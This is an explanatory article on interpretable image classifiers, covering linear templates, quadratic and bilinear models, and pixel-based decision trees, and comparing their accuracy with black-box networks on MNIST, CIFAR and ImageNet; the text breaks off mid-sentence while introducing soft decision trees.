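# How accurately transparent classifiers recognise images from raw pixels

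## What counts as a transparent image classifier, and the three benchmarks

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture one label, such as "seven" or "frog", from a fixed list. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can say what most of these numbers mean. Other classifiers are transparent, meaning that a person can inspect every step between the image and the label and state what it does. The question is how much accuracy a classifier loses by being transparent.

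A program receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A grey image 28 pixels wide and 28 high is a list of 784 brightness values, and a colour image needs three values per pixel. These values are raw pixels, and they still count as raw if someone only rescales them or turns each one into bits by comparing it with thresholds (binarisation). The input no longer counts as raw when a person writes a rule that computes something else, such as a histogram of the edge directions in each corner of the picture, and feeds the result to the classifier. A model that uses such hand-designed features may be perfectly readable, but a person solved part of the problem before training began.

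During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers in the classifier until it labels most of a training set correctly. Accuracy is the share of correct labels on a test set, which contains only images not used in training. The accuracy gap is the black-box model's accuracy minus the transparent model's on the same test set, in percentage points. When both accuracies are close to 100%, a small gap can obscure a large difference in error rates. If a convolutional network scores 99.75% and a transparent model scores 95%, the gap is 4.75 points, but the transparent model makes twenty times as many mistakes.

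### Why a convolutional network counts as a black box

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a convolutional network that researchers still use as a standard of comparison. Its first layer slides 64 small filters across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the 147 values in a 7×7 patch of pixels (three colour values per pixel) by its learned weights and adds up the products. Later layers do much the same to the outputs of earlier layers. Along the way, the network sets negative values to zero, and shortcuts add a block's input to its output. At the end, the network averages each of 2,048 feature maps over the whole image, and one last layer turns those averages into 1,000 class scores.

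The network is a black box in the sense that its learned internal steps have no meaning that a person can read off. Anyone can download its 25.6 million weights and repeat the arithmetic, but a value thirty layers in is the result of repeated weighted sums, and neither the design nor the training attaches a description to it.

Vision transformers have the same problem. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers with a learned linear map. Attention then replaces each patch's list with a mixture drawn from all the patches, in proportions that the network computes afresh for every image. The procedure is short and public, but the learned lists have no particular meaning to a reader.

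### Three senses of "transparent"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticised papers for calling their models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three senses of transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and all the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A decision tree that labels a digit after checking the brightness of three pixels easily qualifies. A linear classifier for 28×28 digits has one weight per pixel for each of the ten digits, so a prediction takes 7,840 multiplications, or a little over two hours at one per second. ResNet-50 needs 3.8 billion multiply-adds for one image, which would take about 120 years at the same pace. Even two hours may not count as reasonable, and Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable,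 because a big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For trees, he also distinguished the size of the model from the work needed for one prediction, since a tree may be enormous while the path any single image takes through it is short.

Decomposability is a less demanding criterion. It requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation, however many there are. In the linear digit classifier, the weight that connects the centre pixel to "zero" should be negative, because a handwritten zero has a hole in the middle. This explanation is valid but fragile, because it depends on the people who prepared the digits having centred them. If the digits were moved five pixels to the left, the same weight would refer to a different part of the stroke. Lipton noted that pre-processing can change the meaning of linear weights in general. He also required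 that each input make sense by itself, and pixels are a borderline case. Everyone knows what a pixel measures, but the brightness of one pixel in a photograph of a dog reveals almost nothing about dogs.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's usage, concerns the training procedure. For a linear digit classifier with a standard loss and a penalty on large weights, one can prove that exactly one set of weights is best and that training will approach it. Deep networks have no such proof. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained ResNet-50 a hundred times, changing only the random seed, and got accuracies on ImageNet photographs from 79.50% to 79.98%. This narrow range is reassuring in practice, but it was observed after training, not proved in advance.

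Later writers have changed the meaning of the third term, algorithmic transparency. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not fit Lipton's version very well, because a heuristic search with no guarantees can produce a three-question tree that a child could follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for a mathematical path from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny, which is closer to what most people expect of a transparent classifier. That expectation is mostly about decomposability. Whether a person could work through the whole calculation is a separate question, which depends mostly on the calculation's size.

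### Four things that can be transparent

Image models called "interpretable" or "white-box" differ in how much of the model is open to inspection, and this greatly affects their accuracy.

The strictest definition requires every step from the pixels to the label to be transparent. A decision tree that tests single pixels meets it, as does a set of logical rules over binarised pixels, because a reader can start from the brightness values and follow the stated operations to the label.

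Some models are transparent in the mathematical form of their layers. Every layer of a white-box transformer, for example, follows from a stated objective, so a reader can tell what kind of operation it performs and why it is there. Training still sets the weights, however, and a single weight may be no easier to interpret than one in ResNet-50.

In others, the transparent part is how the classifier combines local evidence. BagNets are convolutional networks with small receptive fields, meaning that each output depends on only a small region of the image. The network scores many small patches separately and averages the scores, so anyone can see how much each patch contributed to the label "dog", but not why a particular patch of fur scored highly.

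The least demanding version makes only the final decision stage readable and keeps an ordinary backbone, the part of a network that turns pixels into learned features. For example, a decision tree over the classes, with questions such as "animal or vehicle?" near the top, might replace the usual last layer. If such a model comes close to ResNet-50's accuracy while using ResNet-50's own backbone, the result shows that the last step can be readable with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't explain the millions of weights underneath.

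### MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet

Most of the evidence comes from three families of test images, which grow harder in a fairly convenient order.

| Benchmark | Image | Numbers per image | Classes | Training images | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | about 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | 1% |
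| ImageNet-1K | varies; usually cropped to 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-32 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 0.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

MNIST, from 1994, consists of digits handwritten by American census workers and high-school students. Its makers scaled each digit to fit a 20×20 box and placed its centre of mass in the middle of the frame, which removes much of the difficulty of vision. A given pixel means roughly the same thing in every image, which helps any model that treats pixels one by one. The test set has 10,000 images, so a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy is ten digits. At least four labels in the dataset are wrong.

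CIFAR-10 is less uniform. It contains tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks, with no standard position, pose or background. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size but a hundred classes, so it has 500 training images per class instead of CIFAR-10's 5,000 (*ASP*, 2023). Both have 10,000 test images.

ImageNet-1K is the dataset used in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a competition that began in 2010. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they gathered photographs from search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the object in question. When they rechecked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors. Some classes are very fine, including 120 breeds of dog. After the usual cropping, one image holds 192 times as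 many numbers as an MNIST digit.

An ImageNet photograph has one official label even if it shows several objects, so a classifier can name something in the picture and still be marked wrong. Researchers therefore report both top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is the model's first guess, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose true class is among its first five. For AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, *StableTTA* (2026) lists 56.5% top-1 and 79.1% top-5 with the standard downloadable weights. Random guessing gets 0.1% and 0.5%. The competition ranked entries by top-5 error, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification track. A trained human has a top-5 error of about 5%.

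The organisers withheld the labels of the 100,000 test images. Most papers therefore report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments.

Training on full ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so researchers also use smaller versions, intermediate in size between it and CIFAR. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, shrank every image to 32×32 pixels and kept all thousand classes. On this dataset, ImageNet-32, a wide residual network (a ResNet variant with more filters per layer) reached 59.0% top-1 accuracy, about the same as AlexNet's original score on full-sized images. The study's best result was 67.7% at 64×64 pixels and 40.1% at 16×16. Tiny-ImageNet reduces the number of classes as well as the image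 size, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

### How well black-box models do

The accuracy gap between a transparent classifier and a black box depends on which black box is used for comparison. The biggest source of confusion is extra training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained their best vision transformer on JFT-300M, an in-house Google collection of 303 million images, over 200 times as many as in ImageNet-1K, before adapting it to each benchmark. Its accuracy is therefore not directly comparable with that of a transparent model trained only on 50,000 CIFAR images.

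Two papers from 2026 show the split on ImageNet between models trained on ImageNet-1K alone and models that also use outside data. *ViT-5* reports 86.0% for a transformer that learned from ImageNet-1K alone and used 384×384 inputs. In its comparison, the best earlier transformer reached 85.4% and the best earlier convolutional network reached 85.5%. *Xray-Visual Models* reports 89.3% for linear probing with large outside datasets. In linear probing, researchers freeze the backbone and train a single linear layer on top. The paper claims a record for linear probing, not for ImageNet as a whole.

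| Benchmark | Black-box model | Top-1 accuracy | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5, an early convolutional network (1998) | about 99% | no |
| MNIST | Single convolutional network (2016) | 99.75% | no |
| MNIST | Small vision transformer | 99.65% | no |
| MNIST | Three convolutional networks voting together (2020) | 99.91% | no |
| CIFAR-10 | Maxout network (2013), listed by He and colleagues | 90.6% | no |
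| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, He and colleagues | 93.6% | no |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-shake network (2017), cited by Chrabaszcz and colleagues | about 97% | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, Wightman and colleagues | 98.3% | yes, ImageNet-1K |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer ViT-H/14, Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 99.50% | yes, JFT-300M |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, Wightman and colleagues | 86.9% | yes, ImageNet-1K |
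| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer ViT-H/14, Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 94.55% | yes, JFT-300M |
| ImageNet-1K | AlexNet, standard weights, *StableTTA* | 56.5% | no |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, 2015 training recipe, listed by Wightman and colleagues | 75.3% | no |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, 2021 training recipe, Wightman and colleagues | 80.4% | no |
| ImageNet-1K | Vision transformer ViT-H/14, Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 88.55% | yes, JFT-300M |
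| ImageNet-1K | ViT-5-L, *ViT-5* | 86.0% | no |
| ImageNet-1K | Best encoder in *Xray-Visual Models*, linear probing | 89.3% | yes |

The best accuracies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are so close to 100% that older figures are good enough to use as ceilings. *Vision Transformers in 2022* (2022) lists three pre-trained transformers on CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 99.2% and 99.4%. The 94.55% on CIFAR-100 is a strong result from 2020 but may not be the record.

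The two ResNet-50 rows for ImageNet use essentially the same architecture and training images, but the newer recipe (more passes through the data, heavier distortion of the training images, and a different loss) adds five points. A transparent model with 70% would trail ResNet-50 by five points or by ten, depending on which row its authors quoted. Wightman and colleagues even reversed a ranking by changing the recipe. ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, by 79.9% to 79.6% with a recipe tuned for ResNet-50, but lost by 79.2% to 80.4% with one tuned for the transformer.

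Small differences on ImageNet mean little, since accuracy varied by almost half a point across the hundred seeds alone. Scores also don't necessarily carry over to other images. The retrained ResNet-50 gets 80.4% on the validation images but 68.7% on ImageNet-V2, a later set of 10,000 photographs with the same classes.

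## Linear and quadratic classifiers on raw pixels

A linear classifier is about the simplest program that can turn a raw image into a label. For each class, it multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, and the class with the highest total wins. In matrix notation, the scores are

s = Wx + b

where x is the list of pixel values, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class, called a bias. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines, two standard training methods, both produce this formula and differ mainly in how they choose the weights. Students still meet it early: Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, give it the second lecture of a Stanford course.

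Each row of W has one weight per pixel value, so we can display the row as a picture in the shape of the image. This picture, called a template, is light where a bright pixel raises the score for the row's class and dark where a bright pixel lowers it. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a copy of older Stanford notes, describes the method as template matching because the classifier compares the image with one learned template per class.

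A linear classifier has one weight per pixel value for each class, which gives 7,840 weights for MNIST, 30,720 for CIFAR-10 and 307,200 for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet at 224×224 pixels, it has about 150.5 million, nearly six times as many as ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network and reuses its filters at every position. Nobody could read 150.5 million weights individually, but a person could look through the thousand templates they form, one for each class, in an afternoon.

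### Removing weights with an L1 penalty

One way to make a linear model smaller is to train it with an L1 penalty. The training algorithm then minimises the usual loss plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, where λ is a number the researcher picks. As a result, many weights end up at exactly zero.

A model with a single weight w shows why. Suppose the loss without a penalty is ½(w − a)², so the best weight is a. Adding the penalty λ|w| moves the best weight towards zero by λ, or to exactly zero if |a| < λ. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 2 becomes 1.5 and one of 0.3 becomes zero. A squared penalty, ½λw², would shrink them to about 1.33 and 0.2 but would never make either exactly zero, because its gradient shrinks as the weight does.

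Sparsity mostly buys simulatability. If only 50 weights per digit survived on MNIST, a person could work through a prediction in 500 multiplications, or about eight minutes at one per second instead of more than two hours. The templates may become harder to recognise, however. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others rather arbitrarily, which can turn a blurry digit into a scatter of dots. (Researchers also apply the penalty to the final layer of a convolutional network, where the inputs are learned features and this problem is less severe.)

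### Why templates fail when objects move

For example, a linear classifier could sort images of 2×2 pixels into two classes, "vertical bar" and "horizontal bar". With the pixels in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, the vertical class could have the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and the horizontal class (1, 1, −1, −1), with no biases. The vertical template is then a bright left column, and the horizontal template is a bright top row.

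| Image | Pixels | Vertical score | Horizontal score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bar | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | vertical |
| Top bar | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | horizontal |
| Right bar | (0, 1, 0, 1) | −2 | 0 | horizontal (wrong) |
| Bottom bar | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | −2 | vertical (wrong) |

Better weights can get three of the four right, but no weights get all four. The margin, meaning the vertical score minus the horizontal score, should be positive for vertical bars and negative for horizontal ones. The left and right bars together cover each pixel once, so their margins add up to the sum of all the weight differences plus twice the bias difference. The top and bottom bars also cover each pixel once, so their margins add up to the same number. Getting all four right would require that number to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

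The argument extends to images of any size. Take an image with N pixels and all N of its circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. An MNIST digit has 784 of them, counting the original. If w is the template for a class and Tₖx is the k-th shifted image, the average score is

(1/N) Σₖ (w·Tₖx + b) = w·[(1/N) Σₖ Tₖx] + b = m Σᵢ wᵢ + b

where m is the mean brightness of the image. The first step uses linearity: averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average image. The second step holds because every pixel value visits every position exactly once, so the average image is a uniform grey of brightness m. (A colour image has one such term for each colour channel.)

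This formula doesn't depend on the object's shape. If a picture of a frog and a picture of a cat have the same mean colour, the classifier's average preference for "frog" over "cat" is the same for both. Accuracy can still be above chance, as the three correct bars out of four show, and objects in real photographs don't wrap around the edges or appear equally often in every position. But a single template per class still has to fit all the positions and poses in which the object appears. In an example from CIFAR-10 in the Stanford notes, the learned template for "horse" seems to have two heads, because some horses in the training images face left and others face right.

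### How accurate linear classifiers are

MNIST suits templates unusually well because its makers had already centred the digits. In the 1998 experiments with LeNet-5, a linear classifier on raw pixels labelled 88.0% of the test digits correctly, while LeNet-5 labelled 99.05% correctly, so the linear classifier made nearly thirteen times as many mistakes. A version of the linear classifier with a separate unit for each of the 45 pairs of digits reached 92.4%.

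The plain linear classifier also improved to 91.6% when a program first straightened the digits, by shearing each image until the digit's main axis was vertical, and cropped them to 20×20 pixels. This hand-designed step removed almost a third of the errors, and the classifier used fewer weights.

Later experiments give similar figures for raw MNIST. *Collaborative creativity with Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports about 90% validation accuracy for logistic regression. The widest comparison is in *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* (2022), which tests logistic regression beside neural networks on five sets of small images: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Japanese characters (KMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and street-level photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

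The inputs to the logistic regression were the first 100 principal components of the grey images or the first 300 of the colour ones. Each principal component is a weighted sum of all the pixels, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between images as possible. The model scores each class with a weighted sum of these components, so it is still linear in the pixels and has one template per class.

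| Dataset | Linear, training images | Linear, test images | Network, test images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.2% | 91.5% | 98.5% (LeNet-5) | 7.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.1% | 83.8% | 87.7% (LeNet-5) | 3.9 |
| KMNIST | 81.5% | 67.9% | 92.7% (LeNet-5) | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.1% | 41.0% | 95.4% (ResNet-18) | 54.4 |
| SVHN | 28.5% | 24.7% | 97.3% (ResNet-18) | 72.6 |

The gap on Fashion-MNIST is small partly because the comparison network is weak. The same paper cites 96.91% for a better network, which would make the gap 13 points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the linear model does about as badly on its training images as on new ones. Its formula is too simple to fit the images it already has, so more training images would help very little.

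Using only 300 components doesn't seem to be what limits the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) reports 40.3% accuracy for a linear support vector machine using all 3,072 raw pixel values. The paper also notes that this set-up doesn't use the fact that the inputs are images. Scrambling the pixels in the same way in every picture wouldn't change the result.

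*Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* blurred the CIFAR-10 test images by shrinking them. The linear model's accuracy fell only from 41.0% to 40.2% at 8×8 pixels, while ResNet-18's had already dropped to 27.7% at 16×16. The linear model apparently gets its accuracy from templates that respond to the broad layout of colour, such as blue around a ship, and hardly at all to detail.

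Results for linear classifiers on raw pixels are hard to find for CIFAR-100, and there seem to be none for ImageNet, either at full size or at 32×32. *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* tests logistic regression on other datasets but only neural networks on ImageNet. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who created the 32×32 version, tested it with wide residual networks. A linear classifier for full-size ImageNet would have about 117 weights per training image, so it could memorise a great deal without learning anything useful for classifying new photographs.

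### Multiplying pixels together

A classifier can separate the four bars if it can multiply one pixel by another. The vertical score is top left × bottom left plus top right × bottom right, and the horizontal score is top left × top right plus bottom left × bottom right. Each bar then scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

A score that adds up weighted products of pixel pairs is a quadratic form, written xᵀQx, where the entry Qᵢⱼ is the weight on the product of pixels i and j. Averaged over all circular shifts, it retains both the mean brightness and how strongly the image resembles itself at each displacement, for example whether bright pixels tend to have bright pixels directly below them. This is enough to separate vertical from horizontal bars in any position, but not to distinguish every digit, because rotating an image by 180 degrees leaves these correlations unchanged. A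 quadratic classifier that gave a digit the same scores in every position therefore couldn't distinguish a 6 from the 9 produced by rotating it.

Quadratic classifiers were already much more accurate than linear ones in 1998. One classifier in the LeNet-5 experiments reduced each MNIST digit to 40 principal components, multiplied them in pairs, and fed the resulting 821 numbers to a linear classifier. It reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 88% for the plain linear classifier, though its last step needed only slightly more weights (about 8,200).

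Reading a quadratic form directly is hopeless. Even for MNIST, Q has 307,720 distinct entries per class. Linear algebra offers a way around this, because one can always rewrite a symmetric Q in terms of its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …:

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector has one number per pixel, so it is also a template. The classifier compares the image with several templates per class, squares each match, multiplies it by the corresponding eigenvalue and adds up the results. For the vertical score in the four-pixel example, two of the eigenvectors can be the left bar and the right bar, each with eigenvalue ½. The other two have eigenvalue −½, and each measures the difference between the top and bottom pixels of one column. They cancel what a single bright pixel would otherwise add to the score.

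### Reading a bilinear network

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this idea to a small neural network. Setting negative values to zero, as ordinary layers typically do, makes a network hard to analyse algebraically. In a bilinear layer, each unit instead computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

g(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Bx)

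where A and B are tables of weights and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The final layer adds up the units, so every class score is exactly a quadratic form. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes bilinear layers among the designs that researchers can analyse from the weights alone, without running any data through them.

On MNIST, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large enough to matter. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%, and these looked like parts of digits. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom curve. Negative eigenvectors count against a class, and the strongest one for 4 matches a stroke that would turn the 4 into a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors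 detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. Top eigenvectors are also fairly stable across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (identical ones would have 1).

Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, which is a useful check because appealing pictures can be misleading. They trained a network to output "true" if a digit closely resembled one particular image of a 1, or that image's negative, and "false" otherwise. The decomposition produced one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was the target image. They also used eigenvectors to construct patterns that, when added to a digit, made the network misclassify it. In a network trained without added noise, they found eigenvectors that relied on stray pixels near the border, and changing only border pixels that are almost always blank caused errors.

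Training with noise made the eigenvectors cleaner. An earlier paper on the method, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), had found that noise and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) gave more interpretable features. To measure this, Pearce and colleagues divided the sum of a vector's absolute values by its Euclidean length and squared the result, which gives roughly the number of entries that matter. By this measure, noise made each eigenvector depend on fewer pixels, and weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors.

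Changes in an object's position remain a problem, although a less serious one. When the researchers shifted the training digits by up to seven pixels in each direction, the network learned separate eigenvectors for the same stroke in different places. A quadratic classifier can therefore tolerate these shifts, but a person then has more templates to look through.

### Stacking bilinear layers

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked bilinear layers into a network called a χ-net. Each layer can double the degree of the polynomial that the network computes, so a three-layer network can multiply up to eight pixel values together. They tested it on greyscale versions of the photographs in SVHN, a dataset they chose as a middle ground between MNIST and ImageNet.

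| Number of layers | χ-net | Ordinary fully connected network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

A linear model reached 23% on the same task, so a single bilinear layer added about 60 percentage points. *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* suggests that linear models fail on SVHN because of the varied colours and neighbouring digits, which 300 components may not capture. That can't be the full explanation, because the linear model of Dooms and colleagues did no better without colour. Some house numbers are light on dark and others are dark on light, and a template that gives one kind a high score gives the other a low score. Squaring the match removes this problem, because an image and its negative get exactly the same score if the weights in an eigenvector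 add up to zero.

The χ-nets score 1.5 to 2.2 points below ordinary fully connected networks of the same depth, a gap that Dooms and colleagues describe as near parity. But fully connected networks are a weak baseline for images. ResNet-18 reaches 97.3% on the colour version, almost 11 points above the best χ-net.

Dooms and colleagues also developed an algorithm that finds the most important directions in each layer while taking the rest of the network into account. It could remove about 70% of the three-layer network's dimensions without reducing accuracy. The templates in the first layer were edge detectors and rough digits. In the next two weight tables, about 90% of the weight (measured by the norm) involved a constant input, so those layers mostly added features rather than multiplying them. Only the last layer did much multiplication. This is consistent with the gain of only 1.6 points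 in accuracy from one layer to three, and it makes the network easier to interpret than its depth would suggest. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret, because they may combine features across several layers in more complicated ways.

Even the small network's decision on a single image can be hard to follow. In one case, it correctly labelled a 3 that looked rather like a 9. The feature with the largest positive effect supported "9", and many small negative contributions lowered the score for "9" until "3" came out slightly ahead. The calculation is exact but can't be summarised briefly. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes tensor networks such as these as a tool for taking models apart automatically. It distinguishes the length of a model's description from the difficulty of relating the model's parts to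 human concepts, and warns that shortening the description can make the parts harder to interpret.

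## Decision trees and forests on raw pixels

A decision tree uses only a few pixels of each image, one after another, whereas linear and quadratic classifiers use every pixel. Each internal node of an ordinary tree compares the brightness of one pixel with a threshold, and the result determines whether the image goes left or right. After a few such tests, the image reaches a leaf, which holds a label. Every path from the top node (the root) to a leaf is therefore an if-then rule about pixels. *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning* (2023) learns similar rules from MNIST digits in pure black and white, and each rule specifies whether certain pixels must be black or white.

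### Following one digit through a tree

Suppose that someone has written a 1 as a vertical stroke three pixels wide, in columns 14 to 16 of a 28×28 image. Ink is bright in MNIST, and brightness runs from 0 to 255. An invented tree might process the digit like this:

| Node | Test | Brightness in this image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is row 14, column 14 above 128? | 200 | Yes, so probably not a 0 |
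| 2 | Is row 7, column 9 above 128? | 0 | No, so probably not a 5 or a 7 |
| 3 | Is row 14, column 19 above 128? | 0 | No, so probably not a 4; the leaf's label is 1 |

If the same stroke moves one pixel to the right, it fills columns 15 to 17, and the pixel at the first node is black. The image goes down the branch for zeros, and no later test can move it to the other branch. A different threshold wouldn't help, because the brightness has dropped from 200 to 0. A linear classifier is less affected by this shift, since only the pixels along the edges of the stroke change and the rest of the sum stays the same. A tree could learn to recognise shifted 1s inside the branch for zeros, but it would need extra nodes there and enough training images to set them.

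The standard algorithm for growing a tree is greedy. At each node, it tries every pixel with every useful threshold, keeps the test that best separates the classes, and never reconsiders that choice. A common measure of how mixed the classes are is the Gini impurity, Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the share of the node's training images in class k. It is 0.9 for an even mixture of ten digits and 0 for a single digit. Finding the best possible tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

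Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) report in *Fashion-MNIST* that a decision tree applying at most ten tests to each image's raw pixels labelled 87.3% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Allowing up to fifty tests raised accuracy only to 88.6%. A person could follow one of the smaller tree's decisions in under a minute, although the whole tree may have as many as 1,023 internal nodes.

Both trees are less accurate than logistic regression, which reached about 91% in the same experiments. One reason is that each test divides the training data. A full tree with ten levels of tests has 1,024 leaves, so each leaf gets an average of only 59 of the 60,000 training images, and the lowest tests can easily fit chance patterns in those images.

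### Testing a weighted sum of pixels

An oblique tree has a more powerful test at each node. It compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold, so each node is a small linear classifier with its own template. (Ordinary trees are called axis-aligned, because each test involves only one pixel's axis.)

Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán (2022), in *Pushing the Envelope of Gradient Boosting Forests via Globally-Optimized Oblique Trees*, illustrated the difference with an artificial task. They split MNIST images into quarters and asked whether the two quarters on one diagonal contained much more ink than the other two. An oblique tree can express the answer with two nodes, and their trained tree misclassified 0.96% of the test images. A collection of 1,000 axis-aligned trees did much worse. The difference in ink had to be at least 30, and one pixel contributes at most 1, so a single pixel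 is little help in predicting the answer.

The weights are hard to choose because a small change to one usually leaves every image on the same side of the split, so the gradient methods that train neural networks don't apply directly. Trying every combination of pixels is also impractical, since MNIST has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million groups of three. *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* (2025) proves that the running time of its own iterative method must grow at least in proportion to the number of possible groups of s₀ inputs, where s₀ is the number of inputs the true splits involve.

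Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali (2018), in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*, avoided this problem with an algorithm called tree alternating optimisation. It starts with a complete tree and improves it one level at a time, from the leaves up to the root. At each leaf, it picks the most common class among the training images that arrive there. At each internal node, it holds the rest of the tree fixed and checks how each arriving image would be classified if sent down either branch.

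For example, if the image is a 3, and the left branch would label it 3 while the right branch would label it 8, the node should send it left. If both branches would give the correct label, or both would give a wrong one, the node's choice makes no difference, so the algorithm ignores the image. Every remaining image has a preferred side, so a standard linear classifier can learn to separate the two groups. Nodes on the same level never receive the same image, so the algorithm can train them all at once. It then repeats the whole pass, usually about seven times.

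An L1 penalty removes most of the weights, as it does in a linear classifier. A node that loses all its weights sends every image down the same branch, so the algorithm can delete it. If the algorithm solved each node's problem exactly, the number of training errors could never rise, but an exact solution takes too much computation for oblique nodes. The final tree is also not guaranteed to be close to the best one.

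On MNIST, Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali started with a greedily grown oblique tree of maximum depth 12, then strengthened the penalty step by step.

| Tree | Internal nodes | Share of nonzero weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy starting tree | 410 | 6.65% | 98.05% | 88.97% |
| Optimised, weak penalty | 230 | not stated | 99.91% | 94.34% |
| Optimised, stronger penalty | 37 | 0.95% | 95.73% | 94.31% |
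| Optimised, strongest penalty shown | 16 | 0.22% | 89.39% | 89.81% |

The tree misclassified only three more of the 10,000 test digits after it was cut from 230 nodes to 37. Even the 16-node tree was slightly more accurate than the 410-node tree that the process began with, so greedy training had produced a tree much larger than its accuracy required.

The 16-node tree is small enough to read in full, and its longest path has seven tests. Its root separates 4, 7 and 9 from the other digits. The next node on that side checks for ink in the middle of the left half, which 4s and 9s have and 7s usually lack, so the tree labels a typical 7 after two tests. Another node separates 4s from 9s by the horizontal stroke at the top. The tree's decisions are about as easy to explain in words as any digit classifier's so far, but it mislabels one digit in ten.

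Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales (2018), in *Deep Neural Decision Trees*, argue that a tree is uninterpretable if a node uses all the features. That seems right for a table of medical measurements, since a weighted sum of age, blood pressure and forty other quantities has no obvious meaning. Pixel weights are easier to interpret, because a person can view all 784 as one picture, and a sparse node may show only a stroke or two. Their alternative also scales badly, because it divides every feature into intervals and creates a leaf for every combination. With two intervals per pixel, an MNIST tree would have 2⁷⁸⁴ leaves. They tested the method only on tabular data, and when a table had more than twelve features, they used several trees, each on a random subset of the features.

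### Soft trees and what a network can teach them

Another way to train oblique nodes is to make their decisions gradual. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, gave each inner node i a filter wᵢ (a template with one weight per pixel) and a bias bᵢ. The probability of going right is

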